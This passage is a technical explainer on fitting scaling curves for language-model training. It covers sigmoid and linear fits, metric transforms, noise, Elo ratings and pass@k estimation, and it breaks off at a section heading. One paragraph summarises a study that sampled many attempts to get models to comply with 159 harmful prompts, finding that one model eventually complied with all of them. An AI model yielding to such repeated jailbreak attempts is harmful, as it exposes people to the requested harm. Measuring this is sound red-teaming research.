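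Shen and colleagues fitted straight lines because most of their chess runs covered only the early part of the curve, and they judged that a ceiling can't be identified reliably without runs long enough to saturate. They compared the slopes of these lines and found that the slope grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens. This result describes returns only within the measured range, so it doesn't require an estimate of the ceiling.

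### Two runs that favored different curves

Cheng and colleagues extended two runs, both started from the same 14-billion-parameter model, from step 200 to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. The line better predicted the run that used 48,000 mathematics problems, while the sigmoid better predicted the run that also used 5,000 coding problems. Scores in this mixed run flattened, so the line overpredicted them by more and more as compute grew. The sigmoid better predicted the mixed run's later scores on two mathematics benchmarks, on the planning benchmark ACPBench, and on average.

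The average R² above 0.99 for the fits up to step 200 appears to refer to the curve of average scores, because every individual fit against GPU-hours had a lower value, from 0.85 for the line on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, to 0.99 for the sigmoid on AIME 2024. Averaging smooths out noise in the individual benchmarks. *EdgeBench* (2026) found the same effect when it fitted sigmoids to agents' scores over 12 hours of interaction with their environments. The sigmoid fitted the average over 134 tasks better than a straight line or several other S-shaped curves, and its error shrank as the average included more tasks.

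A high R² can also mislead because neighboring checkpoints come from the same run and tend to have similar errors. In *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit*, the correlation between neighboring errors was above 0.8. The researchers therefore used a standard statistical score only to rank the fits and relied on held-out data for the formal comparison.

The ceilings that Cheng and colleagues obtained also depended on how they measured compute.

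| Run | Benchmark | Ceiling fitted against GPU-hours | Ceiling fitted against training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics only | MATH500 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Mathematics only | AIME 2024 | 0.361 | 0.379 |
| Mathematics only | LiveCodeBench | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Mathematics and code | MATH500 | 0.904 | 0.909 |
| Mathematics and code | LiveCodeBench | 0.485 | 0.380 |

The values of 1.000 are the upper limit the researchers imposed, so they don't show that the model will eventually solve everything. The mathematics-only model solved 35% of LiveCodeBench at step 200, and the fitted midpoint was above a million GPU-hours. For the mixed run on the same benchmark, changing the horizontal axis moved the ceiling by more than 10 percentage points. Forecasts for coding and planning were less reliable overall than those for mathematics.

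The paper also gives a theoretical reason why both forms can fit. In its simplified model, a language model first selects a strategy and then carries it out, and RL raises the probability of selecting a valid strategy. When that probability changes only modestly over the fitting range, a sigmoid and a straight line both approximate the pass rate closely. Neither is always closer. In one case, where the probability rises from 65% to 95%, the error is at most 4.9 percentage points for the sigmoid and 1.75 for the line. Because the sigmoid is a local approximation in this theory, its fitted A may differ from the pass rate that training would finally reach. The proof assumes a single training prompt and a model that no longer improves at carrying out its strategies, so it doesn't establish which curve a real run will follow.

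Meta reports that pass@1 and pass@16 on the training data of Muse Spark, a commercial model, both rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of RL steps. The announcement also describes smooth gains on tasks that the model had not seen in training. Its text gives no equation, fitted slope or comparison with a saturating curve. The result is compatible with a sigmoid still near its midpoint, so it is little help in predicting where the gains will end. Scores on training data can also rise because the model has practiced those particular problems, so the held-out curve is better evidence of general improvement.

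### Three ceilings

When a pass rate levels off, the limit may come from the metric, the benchmark or the recipe. The metric's limit is always 1. The benchmark's limit is lower if some answer keys are wrong, some problems can't be solved as written, or the checker rejects valid answers. If 3% of a benchmark's keys are wrong and another 2% of its problems are unsolvable, a perfect model will score about 95%. The recipe's limit, which A is meant to estimate, is the highest pass rate a training method can reach with a given model and dataset.

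You can tell which limit a run has reached by comparing it with other runs on the same problems, but not from its curve alone. In the experiments of Khatri and colleagues, running the model's final calculation at higher numerical precision raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, with the same starting model and held-out prompts. The larger Scout model had a fitted ceiling of 0.71, so neither 0.52 nor 0.61 could have been the benchmark's limit. If several models and recipes had stopped at the same level, the benchmark would have been a more likely cause, and the team could have checked the problems that every run failed.

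If the recipe sets the ceiling, a better recipe can raise it, but if the benchmark does, the team needs corrected or harder problems. A team that fixes the ceiling A at 1 because pass rates can't exceed 1 assumes that the recipe will eventually be marked correct on every problem, including those with wrong answer keys.

Ceilings can also change as methods improve. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) fitted sigmoids across thousands of post-trained models instead of along one run, with the base model's pretraining compute on the horizontal axis. For each of six benchmarks, they estimated the score that only 2% of models with a given pretraining compute would exceed. They fitted this boundary to models from one period and tested it on models from the next.

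| Form of the boundary | Average calibration error on the next period's models |
|---|---|
| Same score at every level of compute | 3.6 points |
| Separate constant for each range of compute | 2.8 points |
| Flexible increasing curve | 2.4 points |
| Sigmoid | 2.2 points |

Calibration error is the difference between the intended share of models below the boundary, 98%, and the actual share. The sigmoid did as well as the more flexible curve, but the comparison didn't include a power law or a straight line. The researchers also tested only compute levels that both periods covered, so these results don't show that a sigmoid extrapolates to larger models.

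On four benchmarks, the boundaries' coverage stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended level. On MATH Level 5, a set of difficult math problems, newer models kept exceeding the old boundary. In a separate analysis by model size and release date, Zhang and colleagues estimated that between the earliest and latest dates in their data, the boundary for 13-billion-parameter models rose from 3% to 94% on MATH Level 5 and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro, which mainly tests knowledge. A ceiling fitted to the earlier models' math scores would have reflected the training methods of the time rather than a lasting limit on models of that size.

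### Held-out prompts and public benchmarks

Khatri and colleagues fitted their curves to accuracy on held-out prompts from the same dataset as the training problems, much as pretraining fits use loss on held-out text. They argue that public benchmarks may not be the right metric for studying predictable scaling. Held-out prompts give smoother curves partly because a team can reserve as many as it needs. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points. Cheng and colleagues used 32 attempts per problem, but random variation in the responses can still produce a standard error of up to 1.6 points, four times the maximum for 1,000 prompts with 16 attempts each.

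But a smooth curve on problems like those in training doesn't guarantee progress on others. Khatri and colleagues found that runs with smaller batches stalled early on public benchmarks while their held-out pass rate was still improving. A team that looked only at the held-out curve would have continued training that no longer helped on other problems. The two measures were correlated overall, and larger batches, longer responses and larger models seemed to improve generalization. Interconnects adds that the study doesn't settle how the trends depend on the training data, and says that 8-billion-parameter models can learn to solve most problems of this kind from a simple set of worked solutions.

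Public benchmarks have the opposite weakness, since their problems can end up in training data. Zhang and colleagues checked for this by comparing models' scores on AIME 2025 and the older MATH-500. If models released after AIME 2025 had trained on its problems, their AIME scores should be unusually high for their MATH-500 scores. Across 90 models, the newer ones scored slightly higher than expected, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.15), and the researchers could not rule out a modest effect.

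A team can fit its main curve to held-out prompts and plot several public benchmarks at the same checkpoints. If the public scores flatten before the held-out score does, the fitted asymptote still describes problems like those in training, but the team shouldn't use it to forecast performance on other kinds of problems.

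## Transforming a bounded metric before fitting

A team can stretch the scale of a bounded metric, such as the pass rate, and fit a straight line to the stretched scores instead of fitting a curve that levels off. This is still a choice of curve, because a line on the new scale corresponds to a particular curve on the old one. The transform also affects how much influence noisy points have and whether the fit describes a benchmark's average or its individual problems.

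### Three transforms and the curves they imply

In this table, p is the pass rate, C is compute, and the other letters are constants to fit. Logarithms are natural.

| Transform | Straight line | Same curve for the pass rate | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | log(p/(1 − p)) = a + b·log C | p = 1/(1 + e^−a·C^−b) | The odds of success grow as a power of compute |
| Negative log | log(−log p) = log A − α·log C | p = exp(−A/C^α) | −log p shrinks as a power of compute |
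| Error rate | log(1 − p) = E − k·log C | p = 1 − e^E/C^k | The error rate shrinks as a power of compute |

These assumptions nearly coincide when p is close to 1, because −log p and (1 − p)/p are then both close to 1 − p, but they differ at low pass rates. There, a straight line in log-odds implies that the pass rate grows as a power of compute, and a straight line in log error implies that it grows linearly with log compute. If −log p follows a power law, the pass rate falls toward zero faster than any power of compute as compute shrinks.

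When pass rate is plotted against log compute, the log-odds fit gives an S-curve that is steepest at 50%. The negative-log fit gives an asymmetric S-curve that is steepest at 1/e, or about 37%. The error-rate fit gives a curve that flattens from the start.

### One series on three scales

Suppose a model scores 5%, 20%, 45%, 70% and 85% as compute grows tenfold at each step. The signs in the last two columns are chosen so that higher values are better.

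| Compute | Pass rate | Log-odds | −log(−log p) | −log(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | −2.94 | −1.10 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 20% | −1.39 | −0.48 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 45% | −0.20 | 0.23 | 0.60 |
| 1,000 | 70% | 0.85 | 1.03 | 1.20 |
| 10,000 | 85% | 1.73 | 1.82 | 1.90 |

The log-odds bend downward, with steps of 1.56, 1.19, 1.05 and 0.89. The error-rate column bends upward, with steps of 0.17, 0.37, 0.61 and 0.69. The negative-log column is the closest to straight, with steps that grow from 0.62 to 0.81 and then hold at 0.79.

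Least-squares lines through the three columns, extended to 1,000,000 units of compute, predict pass rates of 98.6%, 96.1% and 93.0%, so the highest predicted error rate is five times the lowest. The error-rate line implies a pass rate of −15% at the first scale because its formula doesn't cap the error at 100%.

### Log-odds, guessing and ceilings

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) used log-odds to compare models from different organizations. The researchers reduced the scores of 77 pretrained models from 21 families on eight standard benchmarks to a few underlying capability scores, the first of which explained nearly 80% of the variation. Within a family, the capability scores rose linearly with log compute. The log-odds on harder tasks were roughly linear in the capability scores, so for a single family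 the method reduces to the log-odds line in the first table. On this scale, abilities that had seemed to appear suddenly followed a smooth curve, and the researchers could predict them from models weaker than Llama 2 7B.

Log-odds bend when the pass rate has a floor above 0 or a ceiling below 1. On a four-choice test, a model that knows nothing scores about 25%, so its log-odds level off at −1.10. With a guessing rate c and a ceiling u, the corrected transform is

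log((p − c)/(u − p))

Khatri and colleagues' sigmoid is a straight line on this scale, with the starting pass rate as c and the fitted asymptote as u. Ruan and colleagues allow only for a floor. They multiply the sigmoid for the error rate by a constant h between 0.8 and 1.0, so the accuracy of weak models can level off anywhere from 0 to 20%. In most of their experiments the best h was 1, which sets the floor at zero.

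A ceiling correction is risky for scores near the ceiling. A score of 94% has log-odds of 2.75 with no correction, 3.44 with a ceiling of 97%, and 4.54 with a ceiling of 95%. At this score, a two-point error in the ceiling can therefore change the odds threefold. Estimating the ceiling by checking the benchmark's answer key for errors is better than fitting it as a free parameter.

### The negative log of the pass rate

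The best-known use of the negative log is a forecast for OpenAI's GPT-4. In *GPT-4 Technical Report*, Achiam, Adler and colleagues (2023) predicted the model's performance on part of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. They fitted a power law to −log p averaged over problems. They noted that performance on individual problems can get worse with scale even when the average trend is smooth.

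*Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023) derives the law from next-token loss. To give a particular answer, a model must produce every token in it, so the probability of success is the product of the token probabilities. If the loss on token i falls as cᵢ/N^α, where N is model size, the product is

p = exp(−c/N^α), where c is the sum of the cᵢ

The derivation assumes that one sequence of tokens accounts for nearly all correct answers, that the loss on each token can fall to zero, and that every token improves at the same rate. The first assumption is doubtful for a reasoning model, which can reach the same answer through many different token sequences.

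In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) tested the transform on twelve benchmarks with models of up to 17 billion parameters. They fitted the smaller runs and predicted runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The predictions were off by 2.0 percentage points on average, compared with 2.5 for a more flexible curve with six parameters. The largest error was 5.6 points, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They did not fit log-odds directly against compute, so the study doesn't show which transform is better. Like the GPT-4 forecast, the study concerns pretraining compute, and they warn that later training can change the relationship.

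For multiple-choice tests, they first rescaled accuracy p to (p − c)/(1 − c), where c is the floor. They measured c by training ten very small models instead of assuming it. On PIQA, the measured floor was 53%, higher than the 50% expected from guessing between two choices.

To allow for a ceiling, one can add a constant:

−log p = A/C^α + E, which gives a ceiling of e^−E

*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) uses this form for pass@k, with separate constants for each k. When Krajewski and colleagues tried it, the fitted ceiling was 1 on seven benchmarks, between 0.90 and 0.95 on three, 0.78 on Winogrande and 0.51 on WebQS. The researchers call the last two values unlikely to be correct, because no model used in the fit came near a perfect score. Yet with this form, the average forecast error on WebQS fell from 1.7 points to 0.3. A good forecast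 over a short range is therefore weak evidence that the fitted ceiling is correct.

### The log of the error rate

Throughout RL training, Tan and colleagues measured the error rate L, their "test loss", on 500 held-out mathematics problems. Their law for a model with N parameters is

log L = −k(N)·log X + E(N), with k(N) = K_max/(1 + N₀/N)

where X is either compute or the number of training examples. For the Qwen2.5 base models and compute, one set of fitted values is K_max = 0.135 and N₀ = 13.1 billion parameters. These imply the following slopes.

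| Model size | k(N) | Fall in error rate per tenfold increase in compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.005 | 1% |
| 7 billion | 0.047 | 10% |
| 32 billion | 0.096 | 20% |
| 72 billion | 0.114 | 23% |
| No limit | 0.135 | 27% |

The falls are relative, so a 23% fall takes an error rate of 50% to about 38%. Halving the 72-billion-parameter model's error would take more than 400 times the compute. Tan and colleagues also fitted the formula to models of up to 32 billion parameters and used it to predict the slope for the 72-billion-parameter model. That fit implies a slope of 0.122, close to the 0.114 in the table. Because the law has no formula for E(N), a fit to the smaller models can predict how fast the largest one improves but not the level it starts from.

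All the reported fits have an R² above 0.99, including those for Llama 3 models. This is weaker evidence for a power law than it seems, because log(1 − p) is close to −p when the pass rate p is low, so the transform hardly changes the data. The smallest model's error rate was about 94%, so a straight line in its log error is almost a straight line in its pass rate. Even for the 72-billion-parameter model, the slope is so shallow that the two lines are hard to distinguish. If its error starts at 60% and compute grows tenfold, the power law and a straight line in the pass rate between the same endpoints never differ by more than half a percentage point, while repeated runs of that model differed by about 1.4 points.

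Over a longer range the line bends. In an appendix, Tan and colleagues describe the learning curves as S-shaped even on logarithmic axes and offer another formula:

L = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α + λ(N)/(1 + (D/D₀)^β)

Here D is the number of training examples, L∞ is the error that no model or amount of data can remove, and λ(N) is the most error that post-training can remove for a model of size N. N₀ is a separate constant from the one above. The slope of log error is near zero at first, steepest around D₀, and near zero again as the error approaches its floor. The straight line in the main text describes the middle of this curve. The longer formula, fitted to the first 30% of training, closely predicted the rest. The researchers keep it in the appendix because they don't yet know how λ and D₀ depend on model size.

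They also caution that K_max, N₀ and E depend on the problem set. The error rate fell at different speeds on GSM8K and the much harder AIME.

### What a transform does to noise

A transform that stretches the scale also enlarges the errors. If a pass rate p comes from n independent trials, its log-odds have a standard error of about 1/√(n·p(1 − p)). The table gives the standard errors on all three scales for 1,000 trials.

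| True pass rate | Log-odds | log(−log p) | log(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.145 | 0.046 | 0.007 |
| 50% | 0.063 | 0.046 | 0.032 |
| 98% | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

Log-odds are noisy for scores near either end of the metric's range, while log error is noisy mainly near the top. Ordinary least squares weights every point equally despite these differences, so a few scores near the ceiling can change the slope of the fitted line.

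Correcting for guessing increases the noise in the log-odds. On a four-choice test with 1,000 questions, a score of 30% has a standard error of 0.07 in log-odds without the correction and 0.31 with it. A score of 24% has no corrected log-odds because it is below the 25% expected from guessing.

One remedy is to weight each point by the inverse of its variance. For log-odds the weight is n·p(1 − p), so with equal n a score of 50% counts about 13 times as much as a score of 98%. Because the observed scores are noisy, it is best to take p from the fitted curve and repeat the fit a few times.

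A binomial likelihood avoids transforming the data. If s of n attempts succeed at compute C, the team chooses the constants that maximize the sum over all points of

s·log p(C) + (n − s)·log(1 − p(C))

where p(C) is any curve from the first table that stays between 0 and 1 over the fitted range, with a floor or ceiling if needed. The transform is then useful mainly for plotting. The choice of fitting method matters in practice. On seven of their benchmarks, Krajewski and colleagues fitted the same equation twice, because the fitted ceiling was 1, but they replaced least squares with a loss that is less sensitive to outliers. The forecast error on LBPP, a coding benchmark, fell from 1.5 points to 0.7, while on GSM8K it rose from 5.6 to 6.4.

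Scores of exactly 0 or 1 have infinite log-odds, but the likelihood can include them without adjustment. Dropping these scores biases the fit, because the weak checkpoints that remain are the ones that happened to succeed at least once. A common workaround adds half a success and half a failure before taking log-odds. But 0 out of 100 then becomes −5.3 and 0 out of 1,000 becomes −7.6, so the transformed value depends on how many attempts the team made. This is acceptable for a plot but not for a point that determines the slope, where it is better to run more attempts at that checkpoint.

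Krajewski and colleagues excluded runs that scored less than 5 points above chance, because noise in those runs disturbed the fit. But selecting runs by score also keeps lucky runs and drops unlucky ones. A cut at a fixed amount of compute avoids this problem.

The binomial formula gives only a first estimate of the noise, because trials are rarely independent. Sixteen attempts at each of 500 problems provide less information about performance on new problems than one attempt at each of 8,000 problems. But when every run faces the same problems, the formula can overstate the noise between runs. Repeated runs of Tan and colleagues' 14-billion-parameter base model differed by about 1.5 points, less than the 2.2 that 500 independent trials would give. Differences in training add noise that the formula omits. A team can estimate the total noise between runs by repeating a few of them, and the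 uncertainty from the choice of problems by resampling the problems.

### Averages of transformed scores

Transforming a benchmark's average score is different from averaging the transformed scores of its problems. Suppose a benchmark has two problems, and training makes the model slightly worse on the easy one and better on the hard one.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate on the easy problem | 90% | 80% |
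| Pass rate on the hard problem | 2% | 10% |
| Average pass rate | 46% | 45% |
| −log of the average | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Average of −log | 2.01 | 1.26 |
| Log-odds of the average | −0.16 | −0.20 |
| Average of log-odds | −0.85 | −0.41 |

When one problem's pass rate rises from 2% to 10% and another's falls from 90% to 80%, the average pass rate falls slightly, and so does any increasing transform of that average. But both item-level averages clearly improve (a lower −log is better), because the first change affects them much more than the second. Achiam and colleagues averaged the logs of individual problems' pass rates, while Krajewski and colleagues took the log of the average, so their exponents aren't comparable.

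A forecast of the average log also can't give the expected pass rate. Undoing the log gives the geometric mean, which is 13% before training in this example, while the average pass rate is 46%. If even one problem has no successes, the average log is infinite. The method therefore needs problems that even the small models sometimes solve, or enough attempts to find rare successes.

A transform that straightens each problem's curve may not straighten the curve of the benchmark average. Suppose the log-odds of passing each of two problems rise by 3 with every tenfold increase in compute, but the hard problem needs 100 times as much compute as the easy one to reach the same pass rate. Starting where the easy problem's pass rate is 5%, successive tenfold increases take the average pass rate from 2% to 25%, 50%, 75% and 98%. The log-odds of that average rise by 2.6, 1.1, 1.1 and 2.6, so progress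 seems to slow and then speed up, though it is steady on both problems. Krajewski and colleagues note that a benchmark's trend depends on its mix of items, but they leave open how that mix produces their law. They also fitted the same formula to the average over ten benchmarks and predicted the results of larger runs to within 1.2 points on average, while noting that it is unclear which form is theoretically right for such an average.

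Whether to average across problems before or after fitting should depend on the claim being made. Forecasting the benchmark score requires averaging first, while a claim about how individual problems improve requires fitting a curve to each problem and then combining the results.

### Intrinsic performance

A team can also let the training runs define the scale. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (Hilton, Tang and Schulman, 2023) does this for agents that mostly play video games. These are small networks trained from scratch, not language models. In StarPilot, a shooting game, an agent earns 1 point per enemy destroyed and 10 for finishing the level. Reaching an average of 5 or 10 points takes some skill at aiming and dodging, but reaching 15 or 20 takes little more, so the scoring makes the learning curve uneven.

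"Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning" replaces the score with intrinsic performance, the least compute that any model in the family needs to reach the same average score. If an agent scores 12 after using 100 units of compute, but a model of a better size can reach 12 with 40 units, the agent's intrinsic performance is 40. The definition uses only the order of scores, so a monotone transform of the score leaves intrinsic performance unchanged.

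This scale suits questions about how to spend compute. Hilton and colleagues found that, excluding an initial period, intrinsic performance followed a power law in model size and amount of play. They used this to work out how the best model size grows with the compute budget. They also estimated that an infinitely wide network would match their largest model's final StarPilot score with about half as much play.

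Intrinsic performance can't by itself predict a raw score. For the most efficient runs it equals compute by definition, so ten times the compute gives ten times the intrinsic performance however much the raw score changes. To convert that increase into a raw score, a team would need to know what score the larger amount of compute produces, and nobody has observed that yet. Hilton and colleagues say that extrapolating to unseen performance levels requires a "natural performance metric", one that follows a simple law on its own.

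"Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning" reports that in CoinRun, where the agent either gets the coin or doesn't, the ratio of failures to successes fell as a power of intrinsic performance. The log-odds of success therefore form a straight line when plotted against the log of intrinsic performance. The plain failure rate fitted slightly less well early in training. However, the paper excludes data from before the success rate reached about 67%, and above that level the log-odds and failure-rate transforms are already similar.

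Ruan and colleagues use a related unit, the compute that a Llama 2 model would need to match a given model. They calculate it from a fitted line, so it can extend past the observed scores as long as the line holds. Tan and colleagues report that they found no equivalent of intrinsic performance for large language models.

### Elo ratings for agents that play alone

Zheng and colleagues wanted to predict performance as well as allocate compute, so they built an Elo rating for single-player games. Every agent plays the same 1,024 reserved levels. For each pair of agents, the one with the higher score on a level wins that level, and a tie counts as half a win. A Bradley-Terry fit to the win rates gives the ratings, with a random player set at zero. Only the order of the scores on each level matters, so awkward point values can't directly distort the curve.

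In tests on Starpilot and Craftax, a survival game with many separate achievements, a straight line in log compute was fitted to runs of 10^15 to 10^17 operations and extended a hundredfold, to 10^19.

| Game | Compute | Predicted Elo | Observed Elo | Error in win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starpilot | 10^18 | 1,152 | 1,111 | +6 points |
| Starpilot | 10^19 | 1,393 | 1,312 | +11 points |
| Craftax | 10^18 | 2,043 | 2,088 | −6 points |
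| Craftax | 10^19 | 2,267 | 2,186 | +11 points |

A line fitted to the average game score matched the small Starpilot runs but missed the larger one, and in Craftax it didn't fit the small runs. The comparison covers only straight lines in the raw score, so some transform of the score might have worked as well as Elo.

The ratings may also be starting to level off. Between 10^18 and 10^19 operations, Craftax agents of the recommended size gained 123 points, just over half of the 224 that the line predicts. In Starpilot the gain was 210, against a predicted 241. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (Neumann and Gros, 2022) reports a definite limit in two board games, where Elo rose linearly with log compute until the agents approached perfect play. Up to that point, playing strength therefore grew as a power of compute.

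A predicted Elo rating also doesn't translate into a game score. The largest Craftax run set a record of 54.0% on the benchmark, up from 20.6%, but the Elo line could predict only how often its agent would beat others in the same league. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that a rating is less informative when people care about what the score itself means.

For language models, the method would add nothing on a pass/fail benchmark with one attempt per problem. If each problem is a match and a tie counts as half a win, model i's win rate over model j is 0.5 + (pᵢ − pⱼ)/2, where pᵢ and pⱼ are the shares of problems they solve. A model that solves 90% of the problems would have a 70% win rate against one that solves 50%, whichever problems they solve, so the win rates contain no information beyond the two solve rates. The method could add something on tasks with graded results, such as the share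 of tests that a program passes.

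## Fitting pass@k

On a pass/fail benchmark, a team also has to choose how many attempts the model gets at each problem. Pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, gives more weight to rarely solved problems as k grows. The choice of k can change a fitted curve's slope and ceiling, and it explains much of the disagreement over how reinforcement learning affects a model.

### Estimating pass@k

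The obvious method is to make exactly k attempts at each problem and count the problems with at least one success, but the result is noisy. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, instead make n attempts, where n is at least k, and count the c correct ones. Their estimate for the problem is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain only failures. With n = 10, c = 2 and k = 5, there are 252 possible sets of five attempts, and 56 of them contain only failures, so the estimate is 1 − 56/252, or 78%.

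Putting the observed success rate into 1 − (1 − p)^k underestimates pass@k on average, because overestimating p raises the result less than underestimating it by the same amount lowers it. If a problem's true success rate is 20%, its true pass@5 is 67%. Over many repetitions with ten attempts each, the formula of Chen and colleagues averages 67%, while the estimate from the observed rate averages 59%. The size of the bias depends on the success rate, so it can also change the slope of a scaling curve.

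Estimating pass@k for rarely solved problems takes many attempts. Chen and colleagues generated 200 attempts per problem to estimate pass@k for k up to 100. Even with that many, a problem with one success gets an estimate of 50% at k = 100, and a problem with none gets zero. A problem with a true success rate of 0.5% has a 37% chance of producing no successes, so only the average over many problems is informative.

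The best sampling temperature, which controls how random the responses are, also depends on k. For one model with 679 million parameters, it was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, where varied attempts are more useful. Using one temperature for both metrics will understate at least one of them.

Using pass@k also means assuming that someone can recognize a correct attempt. One model in the study solved 37.7% of problems with a single attempt and found a correct solution to 77.5% within 100 attempts. When the researchers picked the attempt with the highest average log-probability from the 100, without running the tests, the model solved only 44.5%.

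### Gaining on pass@1 while losing on pass@k

Suppose a benchmark has two problems, and training makes the model much better at the easy one but worse at the hard one.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate on the easy problem | 50% | 90% |
| Success rate on the hard problem | 2% | 0.1% |
| Pass@1 | 26% | 45% |
| Pass@10 | 59% | 50% |
| Pass@100 | 93% | 55% |
| Pass@1,000 | 100% | 82% |

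The easy problem determines most of the change in pass@1. By k = 10, both versions of the model almost always solve it, so only the hard problem affects the change in pass@k. In general, a small proportional change in a problem's success rate p has the largest effect on pass@k when the model solves the problem about once in k tries (p = 1/k). The trained model would still almost certainly solve the hard problem in 10,000 attempts. A fall in pass@100 therefore shows that solutions have become rarer, but not that they have disappeared.

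Cheng and colleagues prove a related result for a whole benchmark, using their simplified model in which RL changes how often a language model selects each strategy. Suppose RL removes every working strategy on 10% of the problems, and the base model's success rate was 0.36% or lower on at most 2.5% of all problems. The base model must then lead on pass@1024 by more than 5 percentage points, however much RL improved pass@1. The RL-trained model can lead instead if RL amplifies working strategies on problems that the base model almost never solves. The proof assumes that a model always answers correctly after selecting a working strategy.

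### Power laws in the number of attempts

On a single problem, the failure rate falls exponentially with the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds 10% of the time, the chance of having failed every time is 35% after 10 attempts, 12% after 20 and 1.5% after 40. Yet several experiments have found that the benchmark average improves much more slowly, following a power law:

−log(pass@k) ≈ a/k^b

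*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains the difference by the spread of success rates across problems. After k attempts, a model has probably solved the problems with success rates well above 1/k and failed those with rates well below it. The unsolved share is close to the share of problems with success rates below 1/k. If the share of problems with rates below x is proportional to x^b when x is small, the unsolved share falls as 1/k^b. If b is 0.3, making ten times as many attempts only halves the unsolved share. If success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, b is 1 and the expected unsolved share is exactly 1/(k + 1).

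Schaeffer and colleagues prove that this pattern of very low success rates produces the power law and, under mild conditions, is the only thing that can. They checked the explanation on Pythia models solving 128 competition mathematics problems, and on repeated attempts to make well-known models comply with 159 harmful prompts. The failure rate on each problem or prompt fell exponentially, while the average failure rates mostly followed power laws. The exception was Llama 3 8B, whose average failure rate fell faster than any power law. It had no group of prompts with extremely low success rates, and it complied with every harmful prompt within the sampling budget.

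On any finite benchmark where the model can solve every problem, the average failure rate would also fall exponentially once k is far above 1/p for the hardest problem. If the model cannot solve some problems at all, the failure rate levels off at their share of the benchmark. A power law in k therefore holds only over a range of k, and extending it far beyond the data is risky.

Researchers usually estimate b by fitting a line to the pass@k curve on logarithmic axes. But the curve's points all come from the same attempts, so their errors are correlated and a close fit is weak evidence. Schaeffer and colleagues instead fit a distribution to the problems' success rates, using the number of problems with no successes to estimate how many rates are too low to measure. On simulated data, this reduced the relative error in b about tenfold, a reduction that would otherwise have taken 100 to 10,000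 times as many attempts.

The exponent can also change as models improve. Krajewski and colleagues fitted pass@k on HumanEval to training compute C and the number of attempts k together:

log(−log(pass@k)) = log A + α·log C + β·log k + δ·log C·log k

The last term lets the slope in k depend on compute, and the slope was steeper for models trained with more compute. The researchers fitted the formula to smaller runs with at most 32 attempts. On the remaining data, its predictions were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points.

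### How k changes a fit to pretraining compute

*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* treats k as a setting that a team can adjust to change the fitted curve. The researchers measured pass@k for Pythia models of 14 million to 12 billion parameters on 128 problems from GSM8K. For each k, they fitted the formula from the previous section, in which −log(pass@k) equals a constant E plus a power law in compute with exponent α.

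At k = 1, E was about 2, which corresponds to a ceiling on pass@1 of e^−2, or 14%. By k = 100, E had fallen to almost zero, which puts the ceiling at about 100%. The same models therefore seem to be approaching a low limit or no limit, depending on k. The 14% ceiling can't be a general limit on pretraining, because many later models far exceed it in one attempt.

The exponent α rose from 0.12 at the smallest k to 0.375 at the largest. Ten times as much compute removes 24% of the reducible part of −log(pass@k) when α is 0.12, and 58% when α is 0.375. Two studies that fit the same benchmark with different values of k should therefore give different exponents, even if their models are identical.

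Changing k also affected how well the small models predicted the largest one. For k = 1 and k = 100, the relative error settled near 10% once the fit included models within about a factor of 100 of the target's compute. For k = 10,000, the fit needed models within a factor of about 30, and the error remained much larger, though below 100%. These are relative errors in −log(pass@k), which is close to zero when nearly every problem is solved, so predicting 98% when the truth is 99% is an error of about 100%. Large k can therefore look less predictable than it is in percentage points.

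The researchers also tried replacing compute with the probability a model assigns to a reference solution. The fitted constants then stayed stable even when the largest model in the fit used 100,000 times less compute than the target, but overall the forecasts were about as accurate as those made from compute.

### How much compute to give reinforcement learning

In chess experiments, Shen and colleagues looked for the best split of each total compute budget between pretraining and RL. Splits with more RL did better on pass@1, while splits with more pretraining often did better on pass@16. The researchers started RL from pretraining checkpoints at 8 to 11 compute levels for each of four model sizes.

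On pass@1, the best share of the budget for RL grew with the budget, from 5% to 32% for the model with 20 million parameters. Early on, a weak pretrained model limited what RL could achieve, but further pretraining eventually helped less. On pass@16, RL clearly helped only the smallest model, and it sometimes made the larger ones slightly worse.

Chess let the researchers see why, because they could measure the probability of every legal move before and after RL. They describe three kinds of change:

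- RL strengthened a correct move that was already among the model's three favorites.
- RL promoted a correct move with a probability below 5% into the top three.
- RL strengthened a wrong favorite while the correct move stayed outside the top three.

The first kind of change was most common on easy puzzles. On hard puzzles, the second and third both became more common. These two have opposite effects on pass@16, which helps explain why it hardly changed for the larger models. The researchers also trained a 1-billion-parameter language model on mathematics and found similar scaling in pass@1, but they report no pass@k results there, so they have shown the conflict between the two metrics only in chess.

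### Whether reinforcement learning narrows what a model can solve

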